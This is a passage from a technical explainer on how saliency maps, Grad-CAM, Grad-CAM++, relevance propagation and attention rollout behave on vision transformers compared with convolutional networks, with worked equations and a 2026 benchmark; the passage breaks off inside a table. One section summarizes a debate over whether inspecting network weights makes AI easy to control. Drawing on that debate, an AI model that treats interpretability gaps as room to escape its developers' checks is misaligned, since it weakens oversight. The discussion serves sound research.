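# What happened to vision interpretability tools when transformers replaced convolutional networks

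## From convolutional networks to transformers

Interpretability researchers study what the parts of a trained neural network respond to and how those parts combine to produce an answer. Between about 2012 and 2020, much of this research was on image classifiers. Most of these were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over a picture, and researchers built several tools for them. Attribution maps are heat maps that score how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. Feature visualization produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Network dissection labels parts of a network by comparing where they activate with where known concepts appear in images. Circuit studies trace the weights between parts to recover the computation they carry out together. From late 2020, the vision transformer (ViT), which is built from different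 parts, took over much of the CNN's work.

### The change of architecture

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. By 2020 it was the usual choice for language tasks, while CNNs still held the records in large-scale image recognition. Part of the obstacle in vision was the amount of computation required. Attention, the transformer's central operation, compares every element of the input with every other. If each pixel is an element, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 elements and about 2.5 billion pairs. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (October 2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a language model treats a word. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduce the input to 196 elements and about 38,000 pairs.

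How well this worked depended on the amount of data. When trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of comparable size unless the training included strong regularization. After pretraining on 303 million images from a Google in-house collection, the largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for the best ResNet (a CNN with shortcut connections around its layers) and about 88.5% for Noisy Student, another CNN. The ViT was only slightly more accurate, but it needed much less computation, using 2,500 core-days on Google's chips, compared with 9,900 for the ResNet and 12,300 for Noisy Student.

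CNNs remained in use after losing their near-monopoly. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) recounts that newer convolutional designs with large filters and updated training recipes closed much of the gap with transformers, and *VisionHOPE* (2026) lists new ones from every year between 2022 and 2025. Hybrids of the two are also common. Dosovitskiy's team had already tested one, in which a transformer processes the output of a CNN instead of raw patches. In stroke imaging, *Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric Data Standardization and Orthogonal-Focal Loss Optimized CNN-ViT* (2026) describes a lightweight CNN for emergency departments with limited resources and reports that CNN-transformer hybrids are becoming more popular. The transformer may not be the last major design, either. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) counts state-space models, whose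 computation grows only linearly with input length, among the competitive designs.

### The safety argument

The move from CNNs to transformers bears on a dispute about AI safety. In the essay "AI is easy to control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They stress repeatedly that an AI, unlike a brain, is a "white box" because its developers can inspect every weight and activation, and can compute which changes to the weights would produce a desired change in behaviour. An obvious objection is that developers may not be able to interpret what they inspect, and that tools for doing so may not work on a new architecture. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argued that nearly the whole essay would have to be discarded if developers train future AI in a substantially different way from current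 language models. So8res (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, expected that insight into networks would reveal their inefficiencies and so lead people to better architectures before it made anything safer. Kaj Sotala, in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, was more hopeful about getting a fairly rigorous toolkit within a decade, provided that the field does not keep switching to architectures that make the earlier work irrelevant. Belrose and Pope do not accept that their case depends on such tools. Pope answered So8res that the white-box point has "~nothing to do with mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of networks). He said it concerns direct optimization of the weights, which works even for someone with no idea how the system functions. Belrose denied that the argument requires future AI to resemble a language model. The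 move from CNNs to transformers is therefore evidence about interpreting a network's internals, and much less about optimizing them, since gradient descent trains both kinds of network.

### A picture inside a convolutional network

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the CNN that the circuits project later studied neuron by neuron. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the dimensions of each layer, which makes it easy to follow an image through the network.

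The input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 7 by 7 by 3 weights. The network lays a filter over one small area of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. Because the weights are the same at every position, each filter produces a 112 by 112 map of responses, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter. Each map is called a channel, and the layer outputs a stack of 64.

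Later layers apply their own filters to the maps below them. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halve the grid's width and height, so the maps shrink as their number grows, from 192 maps of 28 by 28 to 832 of 14 by 14 and finally 1,024 of 7 by 7. A unit (a single neuron, or a single channel taken as a whole) in an early layer depends only on a small window of the picture, called its receptive field. Receptive fields widen gradually with depth.

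The last step is simple. The network averages each of the 1,024 maps over its 49 positions, and one linear layer turns the averages into scores for 1,000 classes. Leaving aside a constant, the score for class c is

score(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) · (1/49) · Σₓᵧ fₖ(x,y)

where fₖ(x,y) is the value of map k at position (x,y) and w(c,k) is the weight from that map to the class. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score is also a sum of 49 local contributions, one for each position on the grid. Class activation mapping, the method of *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), amounts to drawing those contributions over the picture as a heat map. Many older CNNs put several fully connected layers after the last maps, and for them the decomposition is no longer exact.

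### The same picture inside a vision transformer

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It cuts the same picture into a 14 by 14 grid, which gives the 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3), and a learned linear map turns them into a vector that also happens to have 768 entries. This vector is called a token, the term for one position in a transformer's input. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about which patches are next to each other, so the network has to learn the layout of the picture from data. An additional token, the class token, goes before the 196 patch tokens. It doesn't correspond to any patch, and the network uses it at the end to classify the picture.

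The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with two steps:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Here z stands for the tokens' vectors and norm for a rescaling of each vector. The attention layer has 12 parallel heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens based on their contents, then gives each token a weighted sum of information from all the tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from one token to another. A head's 197 by 197 table of attention weights changes with each picture, unlike a CNN's filter weights, which are fixed after training. The MLP layer processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and compresses the result back to 768 numbers.

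Both steps only add to what is already there. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream, and it stays 768 numbers wide from the first block to the last. After the twelfth block, the network normalizes the class token's 768 numbers and, in the fine-tuned classifier, passes them through a single linear layer to get the class scores. It doesn't use the final states of the other 196 tokens.

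### Privileged bases and polysemantic units

It makes sense to ask what a single unit means only if something in the network ties the properties it represents to individual units. Suppose a layer has just two units, A and B, so that every state of the layer is a point on a plane, and the point moves in a particular direction when fur is in the picture. A property of the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature. If the next layer only takes weighted sums of A and B, nothing ties the fur direction to either axis. Someone could rotate the plane by 45 degrees and rotate the next layer's weights to match. The network would compute exactly what it did before, although A and B would have different values on almost every picture. Because the choice of axes is arbitrary, it would not make sense to ask what A means.

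A ReLU placed after the two units turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the state is rotated by 45 degrees before the ReLU, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the rotation now changes the output. The ReLU acts on A and B separately, which singles out their axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

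Features can fail to line up with individual units when a layer has more features than units. In a layer with two units, A and B, fur might lie along A's axis and grass along B's. A third feature, wheels, then has no axis of its own and has to share, perhaps by lying on the diagonal between them. Unit A now fires for both fur and wheels, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay of the circuits project, describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Polysemantic units make circuits harder to trace. As Olah and colleagues point out, when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, what looks like one connection is effectively 25.

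InceptionV1 has a ReLU after every convolution, so all its convolutional channels sit in a privileged basis. The neurons inside a transformer's MLP layers do too, because of the GELU, but the residual stream does not. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through linear maps (ignoring the rescaling), so rotating the whole stream doesn't change the model's output as long as the maps are rotated to match. Even ResNets, the closest convolutional relative, have activation functions on the stream or at the points where layers read it.

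In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter language model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a later post, supports this explanation with an experiment in which a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent showed no privileged basis. Dosovitskiy's team trained ViTs with Adam, so the same may well happen in them. But the outliers look like a side effect of training, because when Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations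 between the stream and the layers, the outliers vanished from the stream and performance stayed the same. The outliers are therefore weak evidence that the other coordinates mean anything.

### What a transformer keeps

The tools built for CNNs relied on different combinations of four properties: spatial maps, local receptive fields, units in a privileged basis, and class scores that are nearly linear in the last feature maps.

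Spatial maps still work in vision transformers, perhaps surprisingly well, given that nothing in the architecture forces a patch token to keep representing its own patch after 12 rounds of attention. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used a statistical measure of similarity to compare tokens in the final block with patches of the input. Interior tokens resembled their own patch most, while border tokens also resembled other border patches. The corresponding positions in a ResNet were much less location-specific. A researcher can therefore still arrange a ViT's tokens on the 14 by 14 grid and read the result as a map.

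A CNN's architecture guarantees that early units have local receptive fields, meaning that each depends on only a small window of the image, but in a ViT this has to be checked for each model. Raghu and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head reaches, averaged over 5,000 examples. They found both short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers and only long-range heads at the top. The short-range heads depended on training data, since larger ViTs trained on ImageNet alone did not develop them in their early layers and also performed worse.

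The MLP neurons in a transformer still have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, which carries information between layers, does not. A tool that examines units one at a time can still run on the residual stream, but there is no particular reason to expect the individual coordinates it examines to be meaningful.

In a CNN, the class scores depend almost linearly on the last feature maps. ViT-B/16 lacks this link because its scores are linear in the normalized class token, which has no location. The patch tokens affect the scores only through the information that the attention layers pass to the class token, so changing them after the last block has no effect. Training a ViT without a class token and averaging the patch tokens instead, as a CNN averages its maps, restores the link. When Raghu and colleagues tried this, the tokens became markedly less tied to their places in the image,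 losing some of the spatial information that makes a map useful.

Attention heads, meanwhile, have no counterpart in a CNN, and none of the old tools had anything to say about them.

What became of a tool depended largely on which of these properties it needed. Some tools ran unchanged on transformers. Researchers adapted others with a small change to the input or to the part of the network under study. Where that was not enough, they rebuilt the tool as a new method with the same aim, or dropped it. None of these outcomes shows whether a tool's results are any good. A tool can run unchanged on a transformer and produce a convincing heat map that has little to do with how the network reached its answer. A rebuilt tool may also arrive years after the networks it is for.

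## Gradient maps and Grad-CAM on both architectures

The simplest attribution maps require only that a network's score be differentiable with respect to its input. This is true of both CNNs and ViTs, so these maps ran unchanged on transformers. Grad-CAM, a widely used map for CNNs, also needs a layer with a spatial layout. Researchers adapted it to ViTs by rearranging the tokens into a spatial layout and changing which layer it uses.

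### Maps from input gradients

Let S(x) be the score that a network gives a class on picture x. The plain gradient map assigns pixel i the value

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot, not that the pixel contributed a lot to the score. Suppose the score S rises with a pixel's brightness x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that S = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the whole score comes from this pixel. This problem is usually called gradient saturation.

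Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline picture b, usually a black one, to the actual picture:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, its full contribution. In general, the values assigned to the pixels add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. The method is slow because approximating the integral takes many backward passes.

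SmoothGrad deals with noise. In deep networks, neighbouring pixels often get very different gradients for no visible reason, so SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the picture, each with its own random noise gₙ:

SG = (1/N) · Σₙ ∂S(x + gₙ)/∂x

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean.

### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one, rather than on pixels. It first gives each map fₖ a weight, the average gradient of the score over the map's Z positions:

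αₖ = (1/Z) · Σₓᵧ ∂S/∂fₖ(x,y)

It then adds up the maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part:

L(x,y) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · fₖ(x,y))

In InceptionV1, the gradient at every position of the last map k is w(c,k)/49, so Grad-CAM gives the same heat map as class activation mapping, with the negative contributions removed. Unlike class activation mapping, Grad-CAM works on CNNs that have several layers after the last maps. Both methods give a coarse heat map, because the 7 by 7 grid has to be enlarged 32 times in each direction to cover a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

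Researchers had reason to distrust saliency maps before transformers arrived. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. A map that stays the same in these tests can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its values changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, because the method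 multiplies the gradient by the input image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the contrast between the methods, reporting that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well on tasks built to remove confounding factors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be of no use for a practical task. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) have since applied a version of the weight test to transformers, randomizing ten layers at a time in two ViTs and several CNNs. They found moderate to strong changes across the methods they tried.

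### Adapting Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

ViT-B/16 has no feature maps, so adapting Grad-CAM to it means dropping the class token, arranging the patch tokens on their 14 by 14 grid, and treating each of the 768 coordinates as a channel. This takes only a few lines of code. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a guide for programmers, does it for a model with 145 tokens, 144 of which form a 12 by 12 grid.

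Grad-CAM's arithmetic doesn't require independently meaningful channels, which the residual stream may lack because it has no privileged basis. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists such channels among the method's assumptions. Before the final ReLU, the value at each patch is the dot product of the patch's token and the average gradient. Rotating the coordinates rotates both vectors together, so their dot product doesn't change. Grad-CAM does need each token to stay tied to its own patch, and Raghu and colleagues found that this largely holds in ViTs with a class token.

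The choice of layer causes more trouble. On a CNN, the natural target is the last set of feature maps. The equivalent in a ViT is the output of the last block, but the classifier doesn't use the patch tokens there, so their gradients are zero. Any weights αₖ computed from those gradients are also zero, and the map is blank. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a guide to an open-source library of image models, advises against this layer for that reason. The usual fix is to target the first normalization layer in the last block, just before attention, because the patch tokens can still affect the class token through the one remaining attention layer.

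This is only one of many choices. A researcher can read the tokens at several points in any of the 12 blocks, or use the attention weights instead, and take the gradients from the patch tokens or the class token. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for a single ViT-B/16. When they drew these for a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the inverse of a correct map. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the final one.

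### The 2026 benchmark

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks. Six of the methods use input gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients with random baselines. Two more are Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Occlusion, RISE and LIME treat the network as a black box and measure how its score changes when parts of the image are hidden. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, both built for transformers, were run only on ViT-B/16.

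Nishankar and colleagues tested one CNN (ResNet-50), the plain ViT-B/16, and six later designs that mix information between positions in other ways. They gave every network the same 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. They computed each map for the class the network predicted, then rated the maps on how well they located the object, how faithfully they reflected the network's behaviour, how stable and how concentrated they were, and how long they took to compute.

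Nishankar and colleagues used two scores to measure how well the maps located objects. The pointing score is the share of pictures in which the pixel with the map's highest value falls inside a rectangle around the object. The mask score is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's exact outline. The table gives their results for three of the methods.

| Network | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, mask | VarGrad, mask |
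|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global attention | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a downsampled grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
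| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The pointing scores are inflated because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be large and central. The rectangles cover 59% of the picture on average, so a random pixel lands inside one about 61% of the time, and almost any compact map that peaks near the middle gets a high score. Grad-CAM has a perfect pointing score of 1.00 on Swin-B but a mask score of 0.51, meaning about half of the map's total value lies off the object. None of the six methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested against exact outlines scored above 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which had looked worse than Grad-CAM on most of the transformers, matched it on two of the eight networks and beat it on three.

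The mask score has its own bias toward maps that work pixel by pixel and against Grad-CAM, because a grid with cells 32 pixels wide can't follow the outline of a dog's leg. Even so, Grad-CAM scored higher than VarGrad on the plain ViT-B/16, 0.56 to 0.40.

Grad-CAM, which had to be adapted for ViTs, held up better in the basic move from a CNN to a ViT than the methods that ran unchanged. Its mask score went from 0.58 on ResNet-50 to 0.56 on ViT-B/16, while the plain gradient's fell from 0.44 to 0.30. The pointing scores follow the same pattern. The plain gradient dropped from 0.82 to 0.65 and integrated gradients from 0.92 to 0.64, which left both close to the score of a random map. SmoothGrad lost less, going from 0.97 to 0.85.

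Grad-CAM's real failure was on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. This form of attention needs less computation because the amount grows only in proportion to the number of positions. Both sizes of EfficientViT seem to be using the object, because integrated gradients had a pointing score of 0.90 on each. EfficientViT also ends with an ordinary 7 by 7 grid of features. Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of the features varied much less across this grid than in Swin-B. They attribute this to linear attention giving every position access to the whole picture. That can't be the full explanation, since every position in ViT-B/16 has the same access and Grad-CAM works there.

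### Whether rankings carry over

Nishankar and colleagues also tested whether a method that does well on one network tends to do well on another. They ranked the methods on each network and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of networks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is what shuffled rankings give. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

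They conclude that rankings established on CNNs don't reliably transfer to transformers. The 0.35 figure supports a broader and weaker claim. Only seven of the 28 pairs formed by the eight networks include the CNN, so most of the figure describes how poorly rankings transfer from one transformer design to another. Because the study included only one CNN, we also can't tell whether two CNNs would agree any better. Eight of the 11 methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so small differences decide much of the ranking on that network.

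The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the design can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their conclusions to the direction of the failures. With eight networks, their statistical comparison of the 11 individual methods could detect only differences of more than 5.34 places in rank.

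### Why Grad-CAM++ breaks

Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than a random map. It differs from Grad-CAM only in how it weights the channels. Instead of averaging the gradients over all positions, it takes a weighted sum of the positive ones, with the aim of handling pictures that contain several objects of the same class. Writing gₖ(x,y) for the gradient at one position of channel k, the weight is

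wₖ = Σₓᵧ aₖ(x,y) · ReLU(gₖ(x,y))

The original formula for a involves second and third derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, showed that the version in most code simplifies to

aₖ(x,y) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(x,y) · Fₖ)

where Fₖ is the sum of channel k's values over all positions. If the product gₖ(x,y) · Fₖ is close to −2, the denominator is close to zero and a becomes enormous. On a CNN called VGG16, Lerma and Lucas found that a was nearly always about one half, but across 10,000 pictures its extremes were around −1.4 million and 560,000.

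These extremes do little harm on a CNN. The feature maps come out of a ReLU, so Fₖ is never negative, and the product can reach −2 only where the gradient is negative. The formula for wₖ discards those positions. A ViT's tokens contain both positive and negative numbers, so the product can also reach −2 where the gradient is positive, and the formula keeps those positions.

Suppose a ViT-B/16 channel's activations sum to −40 over the 196 patches, and the gradient is 0.01 at 195 patches and 0.049 at the other. At that patch, the Grad-CAM++ denominator is 2 − 40 × 0.049 = 0.04, so the coefficient a is 25. The patch contributes 25 × 0.049 = 1.225 to the channel's weight of 2.44, about as much as all the others combined. If its gradient rises to 0.051, the denominator becomes −0.04, a becomes −25 and the weight drops to −0.06. Grad-CAM averages the 196 gradients, so the same change raises its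 weight by about 0.1%.

The stability measurements fit this account. Nishankar and colleagues recorded the largest change in each map over three slightly altered copies of a picture, so lower values are better. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.19 and Grad-CAM averaged 0.27. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ averaged 17.18 and Grad-CAM averaged 1.94. To rule out a coding error, they wrote a minimal version of both methods and ran it on 100 pictures. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.03 but a mean of 18.1, with one picture at 523. It produced no usable map for another 12 pictures. A denominator that only occasionally comes close to zero would produce this kind of distribution.

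Nishankar and colleagues' explanation for the differences between transformers is less convincing. They argue that global attention links every patch to every other, so many terms of varying sign can cancel in the denominator, while attention within windows keeps the sum short. But the commonly used formula sums the channel over the whole grid, whatever kind of attention the network has. Moreover, on Swin-B and PVT-v2 they applied both methods to the final feature map, after all the attention layers. These two networks average that map and apply a linear layer, as a CNN does, so the product in the denominator is the channel's contribution to the score. The denominator would reach zero only if a single channel lowered the score by 2.

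Of the eight networks, only ViT-B/16 has attention between the target layer and the score. Grad-CAM++ also failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 pictures on MaxViT-S, but the target layer there comes after the attention layers, so those failures must have another cause.

Grad-CAM++ has a second problem on transformers, which the denominator doesn't explain. It discards negative gradients separately for each coordinate. Rotating the residual stream changes which gradients are negative, and so changes the map, even though the network's output stays the same. Removing this rule isn't a simple fix, because *Grad-CAM++* (2017) reports that without it the method does worse than plain Grad-CAM.

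### Stability and faithfulness

Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, and they suggest that repeated runs would narrow the uncertainty. The single seed matters most for the stability scores, where a few pictures can dominate an average. VarGrad scored 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2. The evidence that Grad-CAM itself is unstable on a plain ViT also depends on which code a researcher uses. In the rerun, plain Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27, about the same as on the CNN.

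A larger gap is that neither location score measures faithfulness, meaning whether a map shows what the network relied on, which is what users of these maps mostly care about. If a network recognized a boat by the water around it, a correct map would highlight the water, and both scores would penalize the map. Nishankar and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering random sets of 224 pixels and checking whether the network's score changed more when the map had rated those pixels as important. The average correlations were between −0.07 and 0.09, while the results for individual pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.23. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

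The settings may partly explain this. A set of 224 pixels is about 0.4% of the picture, and the benchmark used 20 sets per picture instead of the default 100 to save computing time. A related measure, which hides 448 pixels at a time, came closer to separating the methods, but the result was not significant after correction (p = 0.055). Grad-CAM's value on that measure was positive for ResNet-50 (0.229) and negative for MaxViT-S (−0.093). The benchmark shows which parts of the picture the maps highlight on each network, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the maps reflect what the network used.

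### Other comparisons

Cedro and Chlebus found nearly the opposite pattern in May 2026. They tested nine CNNs and two ViTs on photographs of pets and on chest X-rays, using three random seeds. For an object that covers K pixels, their measure takes the K highest pixels in the map and calculates the share that fall inside the object's outline. The pets cover 29.7% of the picture on average, so a random map would score about 0.30. Grad-CAM scored 0.458 on a pretrained ResNet-50 but only 0.313 on ViT-B/16, barely above chance. Scores for the plain gradient (0.367 and 0.343) and integrated gradients (0.358 and 0.350) differed little between the two models. On X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the plain gradient did somewhat better on the ViT.

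The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement about Grad-CAM. Cedro and Chlebus applied it to a normalization layer after the last attention step, where patch tokens no longer affect the class score and so have zero gradients. Nishankar and colleagues used the layer before that step. Grad-CAM's low score may therefore be due more to the target layer than to ViTs. The disagreement about plain gradients is harder to explain, although the two studies differ in their images, training and scoring.

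Other evidence is weaker. Cheng et al. (2025) show examples of Grad-CAM missing the target regions on a transformer, but they use these to introduce a competing method, and a few examples can't establish how often this happens. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, judge maps by revealing or removing pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's output. They say fast gradient methods usually have low faithfulness, especially on CNNs. If they are right, poor maps on transformers don't necessarily mean that the methods worked better on CNNs.

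Most published Grad-CAM pictures of transformers are hard to evaluate. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to ViTs and related models. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs, and another 17 cited only a code repository. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. The maps were only illustrations in 135 of the papers, but 23 used them as part of a larger system, where an unreported choice of layer can change the system's output as well as the picture.

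## Attribution methods rebuilt for attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, needs a rule for every kind of operation in a network, so it depends more on the architecture than gradient maps or Grad-CAM do. Transformers contain several operations that the original rules don't cover. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers adapted LRP to transformers. Others made new maps from the attention weights.

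### Relevance propagation on a convolutional network

LRP divides one class's score among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units of the next layer down, and so on down to the pixels. Class activation mapping does something similar for a single layer when it splits InceptionV1's score among the 49 positions of the last feature maps.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, give the usual rule for a network with ReLUs, whose activations are never negative:

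Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ · xⱼwⱼᵢ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ⁺

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i in the upper layer, xⱼ is the activation of unit j in the lower layer, and wⱼᵢ⁺ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 3 and receives 2 from one lower unit and 4 from another. It passes back relevance in the same proportion, giving 1 to the first unit and 2 to the second. The total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation, so each pixel ends up with a share of the original score.

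On a CNN, multiplying each input by its gradient also comes close to conserving the score, because convolutions, average pooling and ReLUs are all linear for small enough changes to almost any image. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that in such a network these products, together with the same products for the network's constants (its biases), add up exactly to the score. They argue that this is why gradient methods did well on CNNs.

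### What breaks in a transformer

An attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value, which is the information the head moves from one token to another. Both factors depend on the image, whereas in a convolution one of them is always a fixed filter weight. If the attention weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives a relevance of 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the value. The total relevance is then 4, twice the product that was supposed to be divided between them.

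Layer normalization removes almost all relevance when relevance is computed by multiplying inputs by their gradients. It subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers barely changes the result. The products of inputs and gradients therefore cancel almost completely. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated that the fraction left is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

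Skip connections add a layer's output to its input. Dividing relevance between the two in proportion to their contributions conserves the total, but the individual shares can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel, which can't happen if neither is negative. Suppose the residual stream holds 100 at some coordinate and the attention layer adds −99, which leaves 1. A relevance of 1 is then divided into 100 for the stream and −99 for the attention layer. The shares still add up to 1, but a heat map drawn from them would be mostly noise.

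The softmax, which produces the attention weights, causes a subtler problem. For each token, a head first computes a matching score sᵢ with every token i, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose the class token has a matching score of 10 with a patch showing a dog's face and 0 with a patch of grass. The attention weights are then 0.99995 and 0.00005. If the value from the face adds 4 to the score for "dog" and the value from the grass adds nothing, the head contributes 4 × 0.99995, or about 4. With a matching score of 0 for the face, the contribution would fall to 2, and at −10 it would nearly disappear. Yet the gradient with respect to that score is only 4 × 0.99995 × 0.00005, or about 0.0002. Multiplying the gradient by the score attributes just 0.002 to the matching score. The gradient with respect to the value is much larger, at 0.99995.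 A gradient map can therefore highlight the face without showing the computation that selected it.

### Attention rollout

Researchers had partially applied LRP to transformers before these models were common in vision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank the heads of a translation model but did not trace relevance back to the input words. Attention weights were an easier place to start because they already form a table of how much each token takes from every other.

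A single layer's table is not enough, because by the later layers each token contains a mixture of many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixtures back to the input. It averages each layer's attention table W over its heads, then mixes it equally with the identity matrix I to account for the skip connection:

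A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives each input token's share in each final token.

Consider a transformer with two layers, a class token C and two patches, P and Q. In the first layer, C gives weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to C, P and Q, P gives them 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and Q attends only to itself. In the second layer, C attends only to P. After mixing with the identity, the rows are:

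| Token and layer | Share from C | Share from P | Share from Q |
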